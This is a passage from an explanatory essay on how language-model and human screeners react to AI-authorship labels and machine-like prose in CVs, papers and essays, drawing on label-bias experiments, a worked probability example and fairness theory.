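The models' penalty also depended on the author's race or gender. Without the disclosure, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors 0.14 points above Asian ones, and Qwen rated women 0.13 above men. With the disclosure, those gaps mostly disappeared, so admitting to AI help lowered the favoured authors' ratings more. People's ratings showed no such pattern. Cheong and colleagues used a single article, so their thousands of ratings can't show how the models would treat another text. Still, the result suggests that asking every applicant the same disclosure question can lower some applicants' ratings more than others'.

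The penalty is a tenth of a point here but tens of percentage points in the Queneau experiment, partly because that experiment used forced choices, which can make a slight preference look large. The wording of the label also matters. "Created with assistance" is a weaker statement than "AI-generated", and *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers marked down research papers that named an AI author but not those that disclosed AI help with writing.

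The largest experiment also found a small effect. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on contested topics, then rate how far they agreed with each one under ten conditions. Nine conditions named a source, such as "a person", "a person from China" or a language model, and one named no source. Across 192,000 ratings, attributing a statement to a language model lowered agreement by less than one percentage point in three of the models. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more when the source was "a person" or a language model than when no source was named. In the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, Spitale said the findings suggest "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", which seems a strong description of such a small difference.

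The author's stated nationality mattered far more than the human-or-machine label. When the author was described as "a person from China", agreement from DeepSeek's model was about 6 points lower overall than when no author was named, and about 24 points lower on international relations. A statement about the source can therefore change a model's judgement of the same text, though the human-or-machine label doesn't necessarily have the largest effect.

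The label's effect also depends on the task, as two experiments that included GPT-5.2 show. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, asked eight models how far they trusted answers to health questions. All eight rated an answer higher when it was labelled as human-written. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the logic of online comments, half of which contained a fallacy. The label barely changed the models' ratings.

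The 505 people in Nahar and colleagues' study rated the logic of fallacious comments at 3.35 out of 5 when the comments were labelled "human" and 2.53 when they were labelled "AI". Fallacious comments with no label got 2.40, so the human label raised the ratings and the AI label did not lower them.

Labels seem to matter most when a judge has little else to go on. Trust in a health answer is partly a judgement about its source, whereas a fallacy is in the text itself. CV screening falls in between. The CV states whether Ruth met her sales target, but a label could easily affect whether she seems "a strong communicator".

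### Naming the model

Some forms ask which AI tool an applicant used, and the answer is also a label. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's blog posts under true and false names. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. Claude's posts received 60% of preferences when labelled "Claude" and about 18% when labelled "Gemini".

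Those models could have been responding to a brand's reputation, so Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, left the names out. To remove prose style from the comparison, they had each of ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, and the judges rated the choices on a seven-point scale. The same set scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model". All ten judges leaned this way, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so by raising its scores for sets labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 by lowering its scores for sets labelled as another model's.

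A repeat with research proposals found a smaller overall shift, about 0.2 points out of 10, and the feasibility scores moved in the opposite direction. If Tom names his chatbot on the form and the employer's screener runs on the same model, he might score slightly higher, provided the screener recognises the name as its own.

### Why would a machine mark down machine writing?

One proposed cause is training on human preferences. Companies refine a chatbot by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then training the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. If people consider AI writing inferior, the model could learn to rate it lower too.

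People are biased against writing labelled as machine-written. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, found that raters chose an AI's rewording of a paragraph 51% of the time without labels, and 68% when it was labelled as human-written. They warned that such ratings could pass the preference on to models. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports a persistent penalty for disclosed AI writing across 16 experiments with 27,000 people.

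The claim that models learn this bias from people is much less well supported. In the usual form of this training, people compare two machine-written answers with no author labels, so they have little opportunity to reward a model for marking down the one labelled "AI". Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn the bias indirectly, by coming to treat human judgement as the standard and so deferring to anything with a human's name on it. That could explain why their models had a stronger bias than people did, which simple copying would not. But they didn't test this explanation, and Sun and colleagues raise the same possibility cautiously.

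Another explanation is that models pick up the association from ordinary text. If the phrase "AI-generated" often appears near complaints in the training data, it will make critical words more likely in the verdict that follows. This would also explain why labels unrelated to AI have an effect. When Marioriyad and colleagues labelled one answer as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts on factual questions by 30 points, compared with 4 points for swapping "human" and "language model".

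Germani and Spitale add that a label may change what the model is judging. DeepSeek's model gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's stated reason for the 0% was that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view. That reason concerns whether the statement fits its author, which has little to do with whether the statement is right.

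Sun and colleagues measured attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different parts of its input, in several open models as they rated the health answers. Per word, the models gave more attention to the label than to the answer, and the gap was larger when the label was "human". The gap itself is weak evidence, because a label of a few words will easily get more attention per word than a long answer. The difference between the labels is more informative, though it still doesn't show that the extra attention caused the higher rating.

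Learned association seems the most plausible explanation, because it can account for the effects of date and nationality labels as well as machine labels. It is still a conjecture, since none of these studies changed a model's training to see whether the label effect changed too.

### Four cells

To see style and labels working against each other, an experiment needs all four combinations: human and machine text, each with a human and a machine label. Sun and colleagues' health study had this design. Half of the answers came from health professionals and half from GPT-4o, and both kinds appeared under both labels. The 40 people in the study gave these average trust ratings out of 5:

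| | Label says human | Label says AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional's answer | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o's answer | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The machine's answer is rated 0.25 or 0.22 points higher within a column, and the AI label lowers the rating by 0.11 or 0.14 points within a row. The eight models also gave higher ratings to GPT-4o's answers and to answers labelled as human. The gain from GPT-4o's text may partly reflect better content rather than style, although experts had checked that the two sets of answers were similar in length, format and relevance.

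When the texts were labelled truthfully, the professionals' work scored 3.67 and GPT-4o's scored 3.78. The labels cut GPT-4o's advantage by more than half.

A slightly larger penalty would hide all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth and Tom have equally good records and that a screener adds 0.6 points for machine-like prose and subtracts 0.6 for an AI label:

| | Label says human | Label says AI |
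|---|---|---|
| Human-like prose | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Machine-like prose | 6.6 | 6.0 |

If both applicants are honest, Ruth and Tom both score 6.0. The screener looks neutral to an auditor who only compares AI users with everyone else, but it fails both tests of provenance-blindness because the style effect is +0.6 in each column and the label effect is −0.6 in each row. A blind screener would give the same score in all four cells.

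The balance lasts only while the CVs are labelled correctly. If a detector wrongly flags Ruth's CV, her score drops to 5.4. If Tom leaves the box empty, his rises to 6.6. If the employer deletes everyone's answer to the AI question to be fair, and the screener treats unlabelled CVs as human-written, Ruth stays at 6.0 while Tom rises to 6.6.

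## When does authorship tell a screener something the text does not?

A screener that ignores whether a machine wrote a text has one less piece of information to judge it by. This is sometimes harmless, but it can lead the screener to accept worse work or reject better work.

A member of the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, complained that readers had picked over the AI-like style of a post and ignored its ideas. In the argument that followed, one user compared two reasons for suspicion. An essay in Comic Sans, a font few serious writers choose, may look unpromising, but anyone who reads the essay can judge it and forget the font. But even a careful reader should keep doubting a psychology paper by a researcher known for faking data, because the paper would look the same whether or not the researcher had made up the numbers.

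The user thought it far from obvious which of these cases AI text resembles, but gave three reasons to treat it more like the fraudster's paper. Models still state too many falsehoods. They may also argue more persuasively than people do from the same evidence, so a reader should discount some of that persuasion. And when a thoughtful person leaves a gap in an argument, readers often assume the writer considered the missing point and left it out for brevity. That assumption is riskier if a machine did the drafting.

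Another user replied that signs of AI are a fair guide to what is worth reading, but should not affect the reader's verdict on the text afterwards. The user argued that a reader who judges the same flaw more harshly in a machine's text is prejudiced, like a judge who lowers the standard of proof because of crime statistics. A third user answered that courts are strict because a wrongful conviction is terrible, whereas wrongly dismissing a decent forum post does little harm.

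According to the reply, screeners may consider whether a machine wrote a text when deciding what to read, but not when judging its merit. The site's moderators reached a similar position. Under their policy, revised in July (EA Forum, 2026), software labels posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, and readers decide whether to continue. But the reply is right about merit only if reading a text reveals everything that matters, and the fraudster's paper is a case where it doesn't.

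### The screening-off condition

Let *Q* be the quality of a submission, *A* its author (human or machine), and *X* the evidence that the screener has examined. Ignoring authorship costs no accuracy when

P(*Q* | *X*, *A*) = P(*Q* | *X*)

Once the screener knows *X*, learning who wrote the text doesn't change the chance that it is good. Statisticians say that *Q* is independent of *A* given *X*, or that *X* *screens off* *A*.

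Yudkowsky, in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, illustrates the idea with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery. If we know only that it is night, we should think the pavement is probably dry. Once we know the sprinkler is running, the time no longer matters, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Expertise can work the same way. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a bare claim about rocks, we should believe the geologist. If both then give equally good technical arguments with references that check out, the geologist keeps at most a small advantage.

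Yudkowsky adds two limits. The listener must be able to follow the arguments, and an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that neither argument mentions. Both limits apply to AI screeners. *X* is what the screener has examined and understood, which may be much less than the text contains. A screener that can't tell whether a statistical method suits the data has not examined the method, even if it rereads the page. The fraudster's raw data are not in the paper. A reviewer who obtained them and repeated the experiment would have much less reason to consider the author's name.

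Computer-checked mathematics comes closest to meeting the condition in full. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds: the statement was the right one, the code compiled, it proved that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. None of these depends on whether a person or a machine found the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that another mathematician posted a human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis on the day of Alpöge's release, and that readers reported problems in it within hours.

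The checks settle whether the proof is correct, but as Torres notes, they don't explain it. Judging a prize for the clearest exposition would require different evidence. So whether *X* screens off authorship also depends on *Q*.

### A worked example

Most screeners have weaker evidence than a proof checker. Suppose that 30% of submissions are good, whether humans or machines wrote them. Suppose also that the prose is polished in 80% of good human submissions and 20% of bad ones, but in 95% of machine submissions, good or bad.

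Out of 1,000 human submissions, 240 of the 300 good ones and 140 of the 700 bad ones are polished, so a polished human text is good in 240 cases out of 380, or 63%. Out of 1,000 machine submissions, 285 good ones and 665 bad ones are polished, so a polished machine text is good 30% of the time, the same chance the screener would have given it without checking for polish.

The screener could also check the substance, such as whether the figures in a report add up. In this example, good submissions pass that check 90% of the time and bad ones 5% of the time.

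| Chance that the submission is good | Human text | Machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Before the screener looks | 30% | 30% |
| It is polished | 63% | 30% |
| It is polished and passes the check | 97% | 89% |
| It also passes a second check | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The last row assumes that the second check is as strong as the first and that its errors are unrelated to the first's. Knowing the author makes a difference of 33 percentage points when the screener can judge only by polish, 8 points after one check and half a point after two.

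If the employer accepts anything with a better than even chance of being good, authorship changes the decision in the second row but not in the third. An employer with a stricter standard might still care, because among polished texts that pass the first check, about 3% of the human-written ones are bad, compared with about 11% of the machine-written ones. Checks like these never make authorship completely uninformative, but they make it matter less, until it no longer changes the decision.

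In this example, authorship doesn't justify a flat penalty, because human and machine texts are equally likely to be good. It only affects how much a screener can infer from the polish of the prose. An unpolished human text has a 10% chance of being good, while an unpolished machine text still has a 30% chance.

The example also suggests that when a screener can't find out who wrote a text, it is safer to give polish little weight and concentrate on checking substance. If the screener treats all polish as human, it will put Tom's chances at 63% when they are 30%. Language models learned from a great deal of human writing, so this mistake might explain some of their preference for machine prose, although the experiments on that preference didn't test this. Giving polish little weight would mean that Ruth loses credit for her own careful prose, which in this example was real evidence in her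 favour.

### What if machine submissions are worse to begin with?

This result depends heavily on the assumption that 30% of submissions from each source are good. If only 10% of machine submissions are good, a polished one that passes the check has a 67% chance of being good, compared with 97% for a human one. The machine text would have to pass a second check to reach 97%. If 63% of machine submissions were good, a polished text would be equally likely to be good from either source.

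Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, ran a detector over the abstracts of papers submitted to the journal *Organization Science*. After the release of ChatGPT, editors invited revisions of 11.9% of the papers with little or no AI writing, but only 3.2% of those whose abstracts scored above 70% for AI. They rejected 43.7% of the first group and 69.6% of the second without review. The editors probably didn't know which papers were in which group, so a bias against text labelled as AI is unlikely to explain the gap, though the style of the prose may have contributed.

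Deeper checking eventually makes it less useful to know who wrote a text, but the first check can make it more useful. If we assume, very roughly, that the papers with an invitation to revise are the good ones, and keep the invented rates for polish and the check, a polished human paper has a 35% chance of being good and a polished machine paper has a 3% chance. If each passes one check, the chances rise to 91% and 37%, so the gap grows from 32 percentage points to more than 50. Passing a second check reduces the gap to about 8 points. When good work is rare, a single check can be enough to vindicate a human text but still leave a machine text in doubt.

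When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, AI writing no longer had a statistically significant relationship with the decision, so the journal's figures don't show that AI made the papers worse. Much of the difference may come from who uses AI heavily. AI writing would still be a clue to quality for a screener without access to the authors' track records, but it may add little for one that has them. The same-author comparison relies on authors who submitted both kinds of paper, however, and could miss a modest effect.

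AI use also predicted rejection less strongly when papers were examined more closely. Going from no AI writing to entirely AI writing was associated with a rise of 19 to 30 percentage points in the rejection rate at the first screen, depending on what else the researchers held constant. Among papers that reached reviewers, the rise was about 7 to 9 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second covers only papers that had passed the first screen, but the pattern is what the worked example would suggest.

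*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examines a different collection of papers, 69,209 health informatics articles, and concludes that AI assistance is not simply a marker of lower quality. But all of these articles were in the PubMed index of medical literature, so most had presumably already passed some editorial check, which would have removed the weakest machine-written papers.

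Personal impressions are a poor substitute for such figures. The EA Forum moderators say that fully AI-written posts are currently very likely to be low-quality or off-topic, and they at least have a detector to sort the posts, which an ordinary reader lacks. One argument in the discussion of *Don't let LLMs write for you*, a post against AI drafting, is that readers recognise machine text by its bad habits, so they never count the good machine text that lacks them. They also count bad human writing with the same habits as machine text.

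### Why cheap prose is a weaker signal

Polish carried information in the human half of the example because good authors produced it more often. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an action can carry information in this way even if it has no value in itself. It must cost strong candidates less than weak ones, and the reward must lie between the two costs:

cost to a strong candidate < reward < cost to a weak candidate

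Suppose any applicant would work up to three hours for a better chance of an interview. A tailored letter takes two hours for someone who knows the trade and six for someone who has to learn about it first. Only applicants who know the trade write one, so an employer who receives a letter can infer that knowledge without reading it. With a chatbot, the letter takes either applicant ten minutes, so both send one and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

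Economists have found that AI makes cover letters less informative, as *Labor market signals* (2026) reports. This loss matters most to employers in a hurry. The Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* describes clients on Freelancer.com who receive around 60 applications within minutes and have little besides the bids to judge applicants by.

In research papers, the link between complex prose and quality may even have reversed where AI helped with the writing. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They measured how complex the prose was and whether papers posted since 2023 had reached a journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without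 signs of AI help, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

A screener that had learned from older papers to trust complex prose would therefore be wrong about the AI-assisted ones. Telling it which papers were AI-assisted could correct the error, but so could teaching it to disregard complexity. The result is limited because the detector looked only at abstracts, the models were from 2024 or earlier, and complexity is not quite the same as polish. Kusumegi and colleagues and Gartenberg and colleagues both used a standard formula based on sentence and word length, but the first group treated hard-to-read prose as a traditional mark of serious work, while the second treated it as bad writing.

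According to *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode about a paper by the economist Bo Cowgill, whether AI weakens a signal depends on who gains most from the tool. If skilled people get much more out of AI than unskilled people do, the finished text can reveal skill more clearly than before. In the worked example, AI polishes 95% of good submissions but only 10% of bad ones, because a weak applicant doesn't know what to ask for. A polished machine text would then have an 80% chance of being good, compared with 63% for a polished human text.

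Where AI has weakened the signal, asking applicants whether they used AI may not restore the signal. "I wrote this letter myself" takes almost no effort to type, so the disclosure fails Spence's condition too. The answer helps only if the screener has some reason to believe it.

### When the text is not the thing judged

So far *Q* has been the quality of the submission. But the employer or editor often cares about something the text is only evidence of, and then authorship remains further evidence about it, however closely the screener reads the text.

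Authorship can tell a screener more than the text does when the text is a sample of the author's skill. In *I Stopped Students Using AI This Semester*, the philosopher Manne (2025) told her students that if she set the usual take-home essays, many would use ChatGPT despite her ban, and she would hardly be able to detect it. An excellent essay might then be little evidence of what the student can do. The same is true of a copywriter's trial advertisement, though not of Tom's CV. But if the copywriter would use AI every day at work, an advertisement written with AI could be the right sample.

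Authorship also matters when the text is testimony. A witness statement or a hotel review has value because someone was there. The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes the general point that "text does not screen off thought". Two people may reach identical sentences through different reasoning, and a reader has reason to care about the difference. A person who asserts something stakes some reputation on it, can answer questions about it, and may later change their mind. The blogger Willison (2026) has a similar rule that he writes any text on his site that expresses opinions or uses "I". He also edits AI-written software notes to remove reasons the model made up for his design choices.

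The essay goes too far when it says that machine text can never substitute for human text. A reader can check plenty of writing against the world, as with the Lean proof. Even testimony only needs someone who had the experience to vouch for each statement. If a chatbot writes "I led a team of six" and Tom confirms that he did, the sentence is as good as if he had typed it.

The hard part is trusting people to do this properly. The forum LessWrong, whose policy draws on the essay, requires authors to put AI-written passages in marked blocks. One established author suggested instead declaring that he stood by a piece as much as if he had written it himself. A moderator answered that this was roughly the right standard, but that people, including some of the site's most respected users, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it.

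The reader of a promise needs to know who must answer for it, and it hardly matters who wrote the sentences. A builder who offers to finish by June is bound by the offer even if a chatbot drafted it. Much the same is true of recommendation letters. A professor writing for Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, argues that these letters keep their value when AI helps to write them, because a referee who praises a poor candidate loses credibility with the next employer.

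Authorship can also matter when a text reports work that may not have been done, such as an experiment, a safety inspection or a set of interviews. Inventing a convincingly detailed report used to take time and some knowledge of the field, which gave readers a little protection. A chatbot can now produce the details in seconds. Machines didn't create the problem, since people faked data before chatbots existed.

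### Asking for the thing itself

In each of these cases authorship is a proxy for something else, and often a poor one. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, a post on a statistics blog, points out that a detector such as Pangram estimates who wrote the words, not who came up with the ideas. It also can't detect whether anyone ran the experiment, so it flags a careful scientist who has a chatbot write up real results but not a fraud who writes up invented ones without a chatbot.

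It is usually better to ask for the missing thing directly:

| What authorship stands in for | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| The author's own skill | A supervised exercise, or an interview about the text |
| First-hand experience | Proof of having been there, and answers to follow-up questions |
| A commitment | The signature of someone with the authority to make it |
| Work that someone has done | Data, records, or a contact who can confirm it |

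If *X* and the answer, *R*, together screen off *A*, the screener can ignore authorship again. For example, the employer might worry that Tom's chatbot inflated his sales figures. The tick-box shows that a chatbot was involved, but every figure could still be true, and Ruth could have inflated hers without one. A call to each applicant's last employer would deal with the worry in both cases.

Some readers want human authorship for its own sake, not as a sign of some other quality. One commenter on the EA Forum policy said that good reasoning was only half of what he valued in a discussion, and that the other half was knowing he was dealing with a person. A poetry prize for human poets is similar. In such cases, the direct question is "did you write this yourself?"

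In other cases, the main argument for asking about authorship is that a tick-box is easier than checking applicants' claims, since no employer will telephone 141 former managers to fill one post. But the employer could wait and call only about the few applicants it is about to interview. The tick-box is also least effective against the applicants it is meant to catch, because someone willing to invent a sales record will hardly hesitate to leave a box empty.

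## Is it fair to count machine authorship for or against someone?

A screener can predict well and still treat people unfairly. If AI users' CVs are slightly worse on average, a small deduction for AI use might make an employer's choices more accurate, but Tom would lose points because other AI users' CVs were worse. A screener that favours machine-like prose wrongs Ruth in a similar way, and probably doesn't improve the employer's choices.

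### What merit includes

The simplest argument for ignoring machine authorship is that equal merit deserves equal treatment. Ruth and Tom sell equally well and the job is selling, so they should get the same score. Hardly anyone rejects that principle, but people disagree about whether merit includes the writing, the effort behind it or the applicant's honesty about how it was written.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues put the principle into mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012):

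*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

*x* and *y* are two applicants, *M* gives the screener's decision about each, *D* measures how far apart the decisions are, and *d* measures how much the applicants differ in ways that matter for the job. Applicants who differ little must get similar decisions. If *d* compares only sales records, Ruth and Tom are almost identical, so both a bonus for the chatbot's prose and a deduction for the ticked box break the rule. If *d* also counts effort, they are no longer alike. The formula doesn't determine which *d* is right. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator or a civil-rights group might supply it.

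Effort seems a weak reason to favour Ruth. A teacher may want to reward the hours a student puts in, but an employer learns little about how well someone sells from the evening they spent on a CV. Employers have never been consistent about effort either, because they rarely ask whether a friend or a paid editor helped. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used the records of one editing company, which included 50,971 admissions documents from 2018 to 2025. If a paid editor's help doesn't count against an applicant, it is hard to see why the same help from a chatbot should.

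Honesty is a better reason to count machine authorship against someone. If the employer banned AI and Tom signed a statement that he had not used it, he lied, and Ruth could fairly complain if he ranked above her. But a deduction for ticking the box that discloses AI use can't punish that lie, because it applies only to people who told the truth.

### Who gains from AI help

A good salesperson who learned English as an adult may write a clumsy CV. Until recently, fixing it meant paying an editor or knowing someone willing to help. AI gives more people that help, and second-language writers seem to benefit most.

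Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications submitted to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. They scored the essays with a language model, weighting its scores to match admissions officers' ratings. Grammar, style and clarity improved sharply after ChatGPT's release, and by 2025 the improvement was roughly twice as large for international applicants as for domestic ones. The essays also showed more evidence of leadership and public service, but that trend began before ChatGPT.

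In 2025, an AI detector flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. If every AI user received the same penalty, international applicants would therefore lose nearly twice as much on average as domestic applicants.

This is a good argument against penalising AI help, but it doesn't justify a bonus for machine-like prose. A screener that gave little weight to polish would also help second-language writers, without requiring them to use a chatbot.

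Laurito and colleagues call the cost of satisfying a screener that prefers machine prose a "gate tax". People who can't or won't pay for a good chatbot lose opportunities, and those who do pay are also worse off because they are buying protection from a fault in the screener. The researchers expect the tax to fall hardest on people who already have less money and fewer connections.

If a screener favors nearly all machine prose, as Żatuchin's analysis suggested, the burden on applicants is lighter because a free chatbot may be enough. The burden is heavier if the screener favors its own model's prose, as Xu and colleagues found for some models, because applicants have to guess which chatbot to use or try several. For people who avoid chatbots on principle or for privacy, the burden is mainly having to act against their principles or give up some privacy, rather than spending money.

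### When honesty is expensive

The master's programme banned AI, and applicants signed a statement that they had complied. In 2025, 56% of them still submitted at least one essay that the detector classified as mainly AI-written. Applicants who obeyed the ban were competing with essays that were, on average, more polished than theirs.

Applicants who followed the rules apparently did not lose out overall, because admissions officers marked AI writing down. After adjusting for about 400 facts about each applicant, Isley and colleagues estimated that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 points for the typical AI user. Unmeasured differences between applicants may explain part of this drop. The admissions office ran no detector, so its staff must have relied on their own impressions.

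Those impressions were not very accurate. Isley and colleagues gave five officers up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to the detector. Of the essays the officers thought were more likely to be AI-written, the detector classified nearly a third as not AI-written. The officers rated essays they suspected lower than others of similar quality. After accounting for suspicion and quality, the researchers found no measurable link between the detector's classification and the rating. With only five officers, this evidence is tentative, but it suggests that the officers penalized people who seemed to have used AI, including some who hadn't, but not people who had used it without raising suspicion.

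Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, found a similar pattern among 69 readers with a background in machine learning. The readers could not reliably tell which research abstracts a model had written or edited, but their beliefs about whether a model was involved affected their ratings. They rated human-written abstracts edited by a model above those written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. Penalizing AI editing may therefore count against the version that readers would otherwise like best.

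Punishing disclosure also rewards people for hiding their AI use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Tom has a 20% chance of an interview if the employer doesn't know he used a chatbot and a 12% chance if he discloses it. The employer rejects anyone it catches hiding AI use, and catches a share *q* of them. If Tom hides his chatbot use, his chance is 20% × (1 − *q*), which is better than 12% whenever *q* is below 40%. If disclosing cut his chance to 5%, hiding would be better whenever *q* was below 75%. If disclosing didn't lower his chance, hiding would never help him.

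An employer that wants truthful answers must therefore catch most of the people who lie about using AI or stop penalising those who admit it. The second option is much easier, but it doesn't compensate Ruth for the time she spent writing her own CV. If the employer has banned AI, it also amounts to dropping the ban.

### Judging Tom by the average AI user

Economists distinguish two reasons why an employer might treat groups differently. Gary Becker described employers who simply dislike a group and will give up some profit to avoid it. In the 1970s Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow described *statistical discrimination*, in which an employer with no such dislike uses group membership to fill gaps in what it knows about a person. In a simple version of Phelps's model, the employer's best estimate is

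*r* × (the applicant's own score) + (1 − *r*) × (the group's average)

where *r* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how reliable the score is. Suppose that Ruth and Tom both score 7, that *r* is 0.6, and that applicants who write unaided average 6 while AI users average 5. The estimate is 6.6 for Ruth and 6.2 for Tom. If those averages are right, the employer's estimates will be more accurate than if it ignored them.

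Tom can still object that he had no part in the other AI users' bad CVs. The objection has more force when people can't choose their group, as with race. Tom chose to use a chatbot, though the choice is less free for someone who would otherwise send a CV in broken English. The employer can best answer both of them by gathering better evidence. If the employer checks enough of Tom's record to raise *r* to 0.9, the gap between the two estimates shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, for the same reason that good evidence screens off authorship.

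Accurate averages can also result from earlier unfairness, as Laurito and colleagues point out. If screeners keep passing over people who write unaided, those people will get fewer good jobs, and in a few years their records may really be weaker. A screener that then preferred AI users would predict accurately, but only because earlier screeners had held the others back.

### Why deleting the tick-box is not enough

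To avoid judging Tom by his group, an employer could delete everyone's answer to the AI question. Researchers call this *fairness through unawareness*, the idea that a system is fair if it does not use the sensitive fact as an input. Dwork and colleagues objected that other inputs often carry the same information. For example, a lender that never asks about race can still infer a good deal about it from an address. Writing style likewise carries information about AI use, which is why the style effect remains after the employer deletes the answers.

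Provenance-blindness is stricter, because it is about the screener's judgement and not just its inputs.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, goes further still. A prediction *Ŷ* is counterfactually fair if, for every possible outcome *y* and every alternative value *a′*,

P(*Ŷ*(*A* ← *a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*A* ← *a′*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

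Here *A* is the sensitive fact, *X* is everything else known about the person, and the arrow means "if *A* had been". For Tom, his chance of each score must be the same as if he had written the CV himself. In that imagined case, everything that followed from using the chatbot changes, as well as the style.

If the chatbot moved Tom's best sales figures to the top, a provenance-blind screener may still reward the clearer CV. A counterfactually fair screener may not, because Tom would have left the figures at the bottom. This standard seems too strict for most employers. The screener would have to work out what Tom would have written unaided, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. Kusner and colleagues also had in mind traits such as race and sex, which people don't adopt to improve a document.

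In 2017, Kilbertus and colleagues proposed relaxing the standard by letting the designer name certain effects of the sensitive fact as acceptable grounds for a decision. An employer could then judge a text on its clarity but not on machine-like phrasing. That comes close to ignoring whether a machine wrote the text.

### What blind auditions showed

The best-known evidence for hiding identity comes from orchestras. From the 1970s, many American orchestras auditioned players behind a screen. Goldin and Rouse, in *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), compared how the same musicians did with and without the screen. They reported that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50% and made her several times as likely to win the final.

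The study is weaker than its fame suggests. In the raw figures, women did worse relative to men when they auditioned behind a screen. The benefit appears when the comparison is limited to musicians who auditioned both with and without one. Goldin and Rouse explained this by suggesting that screens encouraged weaker female players to audition, which is plausible. But they acknowledged that some of their estimates were very uncertain, and that the screen seemed to hurt women in semi-finals. In 2019 the statistician Andrew Gelman and other critics reexamined the tables and argued that the data were too noisy to support the famous numbers. The screens may well have helped women, but the study is not a reliable measure of how much.

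Orchestras also had an easier task than a CV screener does. Some laid a carpet so that the jury wouldn't hear the player's shoes, and after that little could reveal that the player was a woman, because a violin sounds much the same whoever plays it. A screener can't hide the clues to who or what wrote a CV in the same way, because they are in the text it has to judge.

Hiding information can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) studied a French trial in which the public employment service removed names and other personal details from CVs. Firms that took part became less likely to interview minority candidates. One reason may be that unusually fair-minded firms had volunteered. Another may be that recruiters had made allowances for weak points in a CV when they knew the candidate's background, and could not do so once it was hidden. A recruiter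 who knows that English is an applicant's second language can likewise forgive an awkward sentence. An employer that hides this information should make sure that awkward sentences count for little.

### Can a screener discriminate against humans?

Laurito and colleagues say that AI models' preference for machine prose may be discrimination against humans as a class. They define discrimination narrowly, as "an impactful choice-pattern that tracks the identity of candidates" without tracking anything else relevant to the choice. In the near term they worry about a "gate tax", the price of paying for a leading AI model to avoid being disadvantaged. More speculatively, they imagine AI agents that trade on their own account and deal mostly with one another, leaving people with fewer customers and employers.

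One reply is that a text's style is not a protected trait. Discrimination law covers characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, but not being human. Ruth could also change her style in ten minutes with the chatbot that Tom used.

This is probably right as a point of law, but it doesn't make the preference fair. Laurito and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on which traits the law protects, and telling Ruth to use a chatbot is telling her to pay the gate tax. Style can also reveal traits that the law does protect. The researchers leave open whether models penalize human prose as such or signs of dialect, class or nationality that appear in some human prose and rarely in a machine's, though they suspect a mixture. To the extent that models are penalizing those signs, the screener's preference is partly an old bias, and a rejected applicant might have a legal claim.

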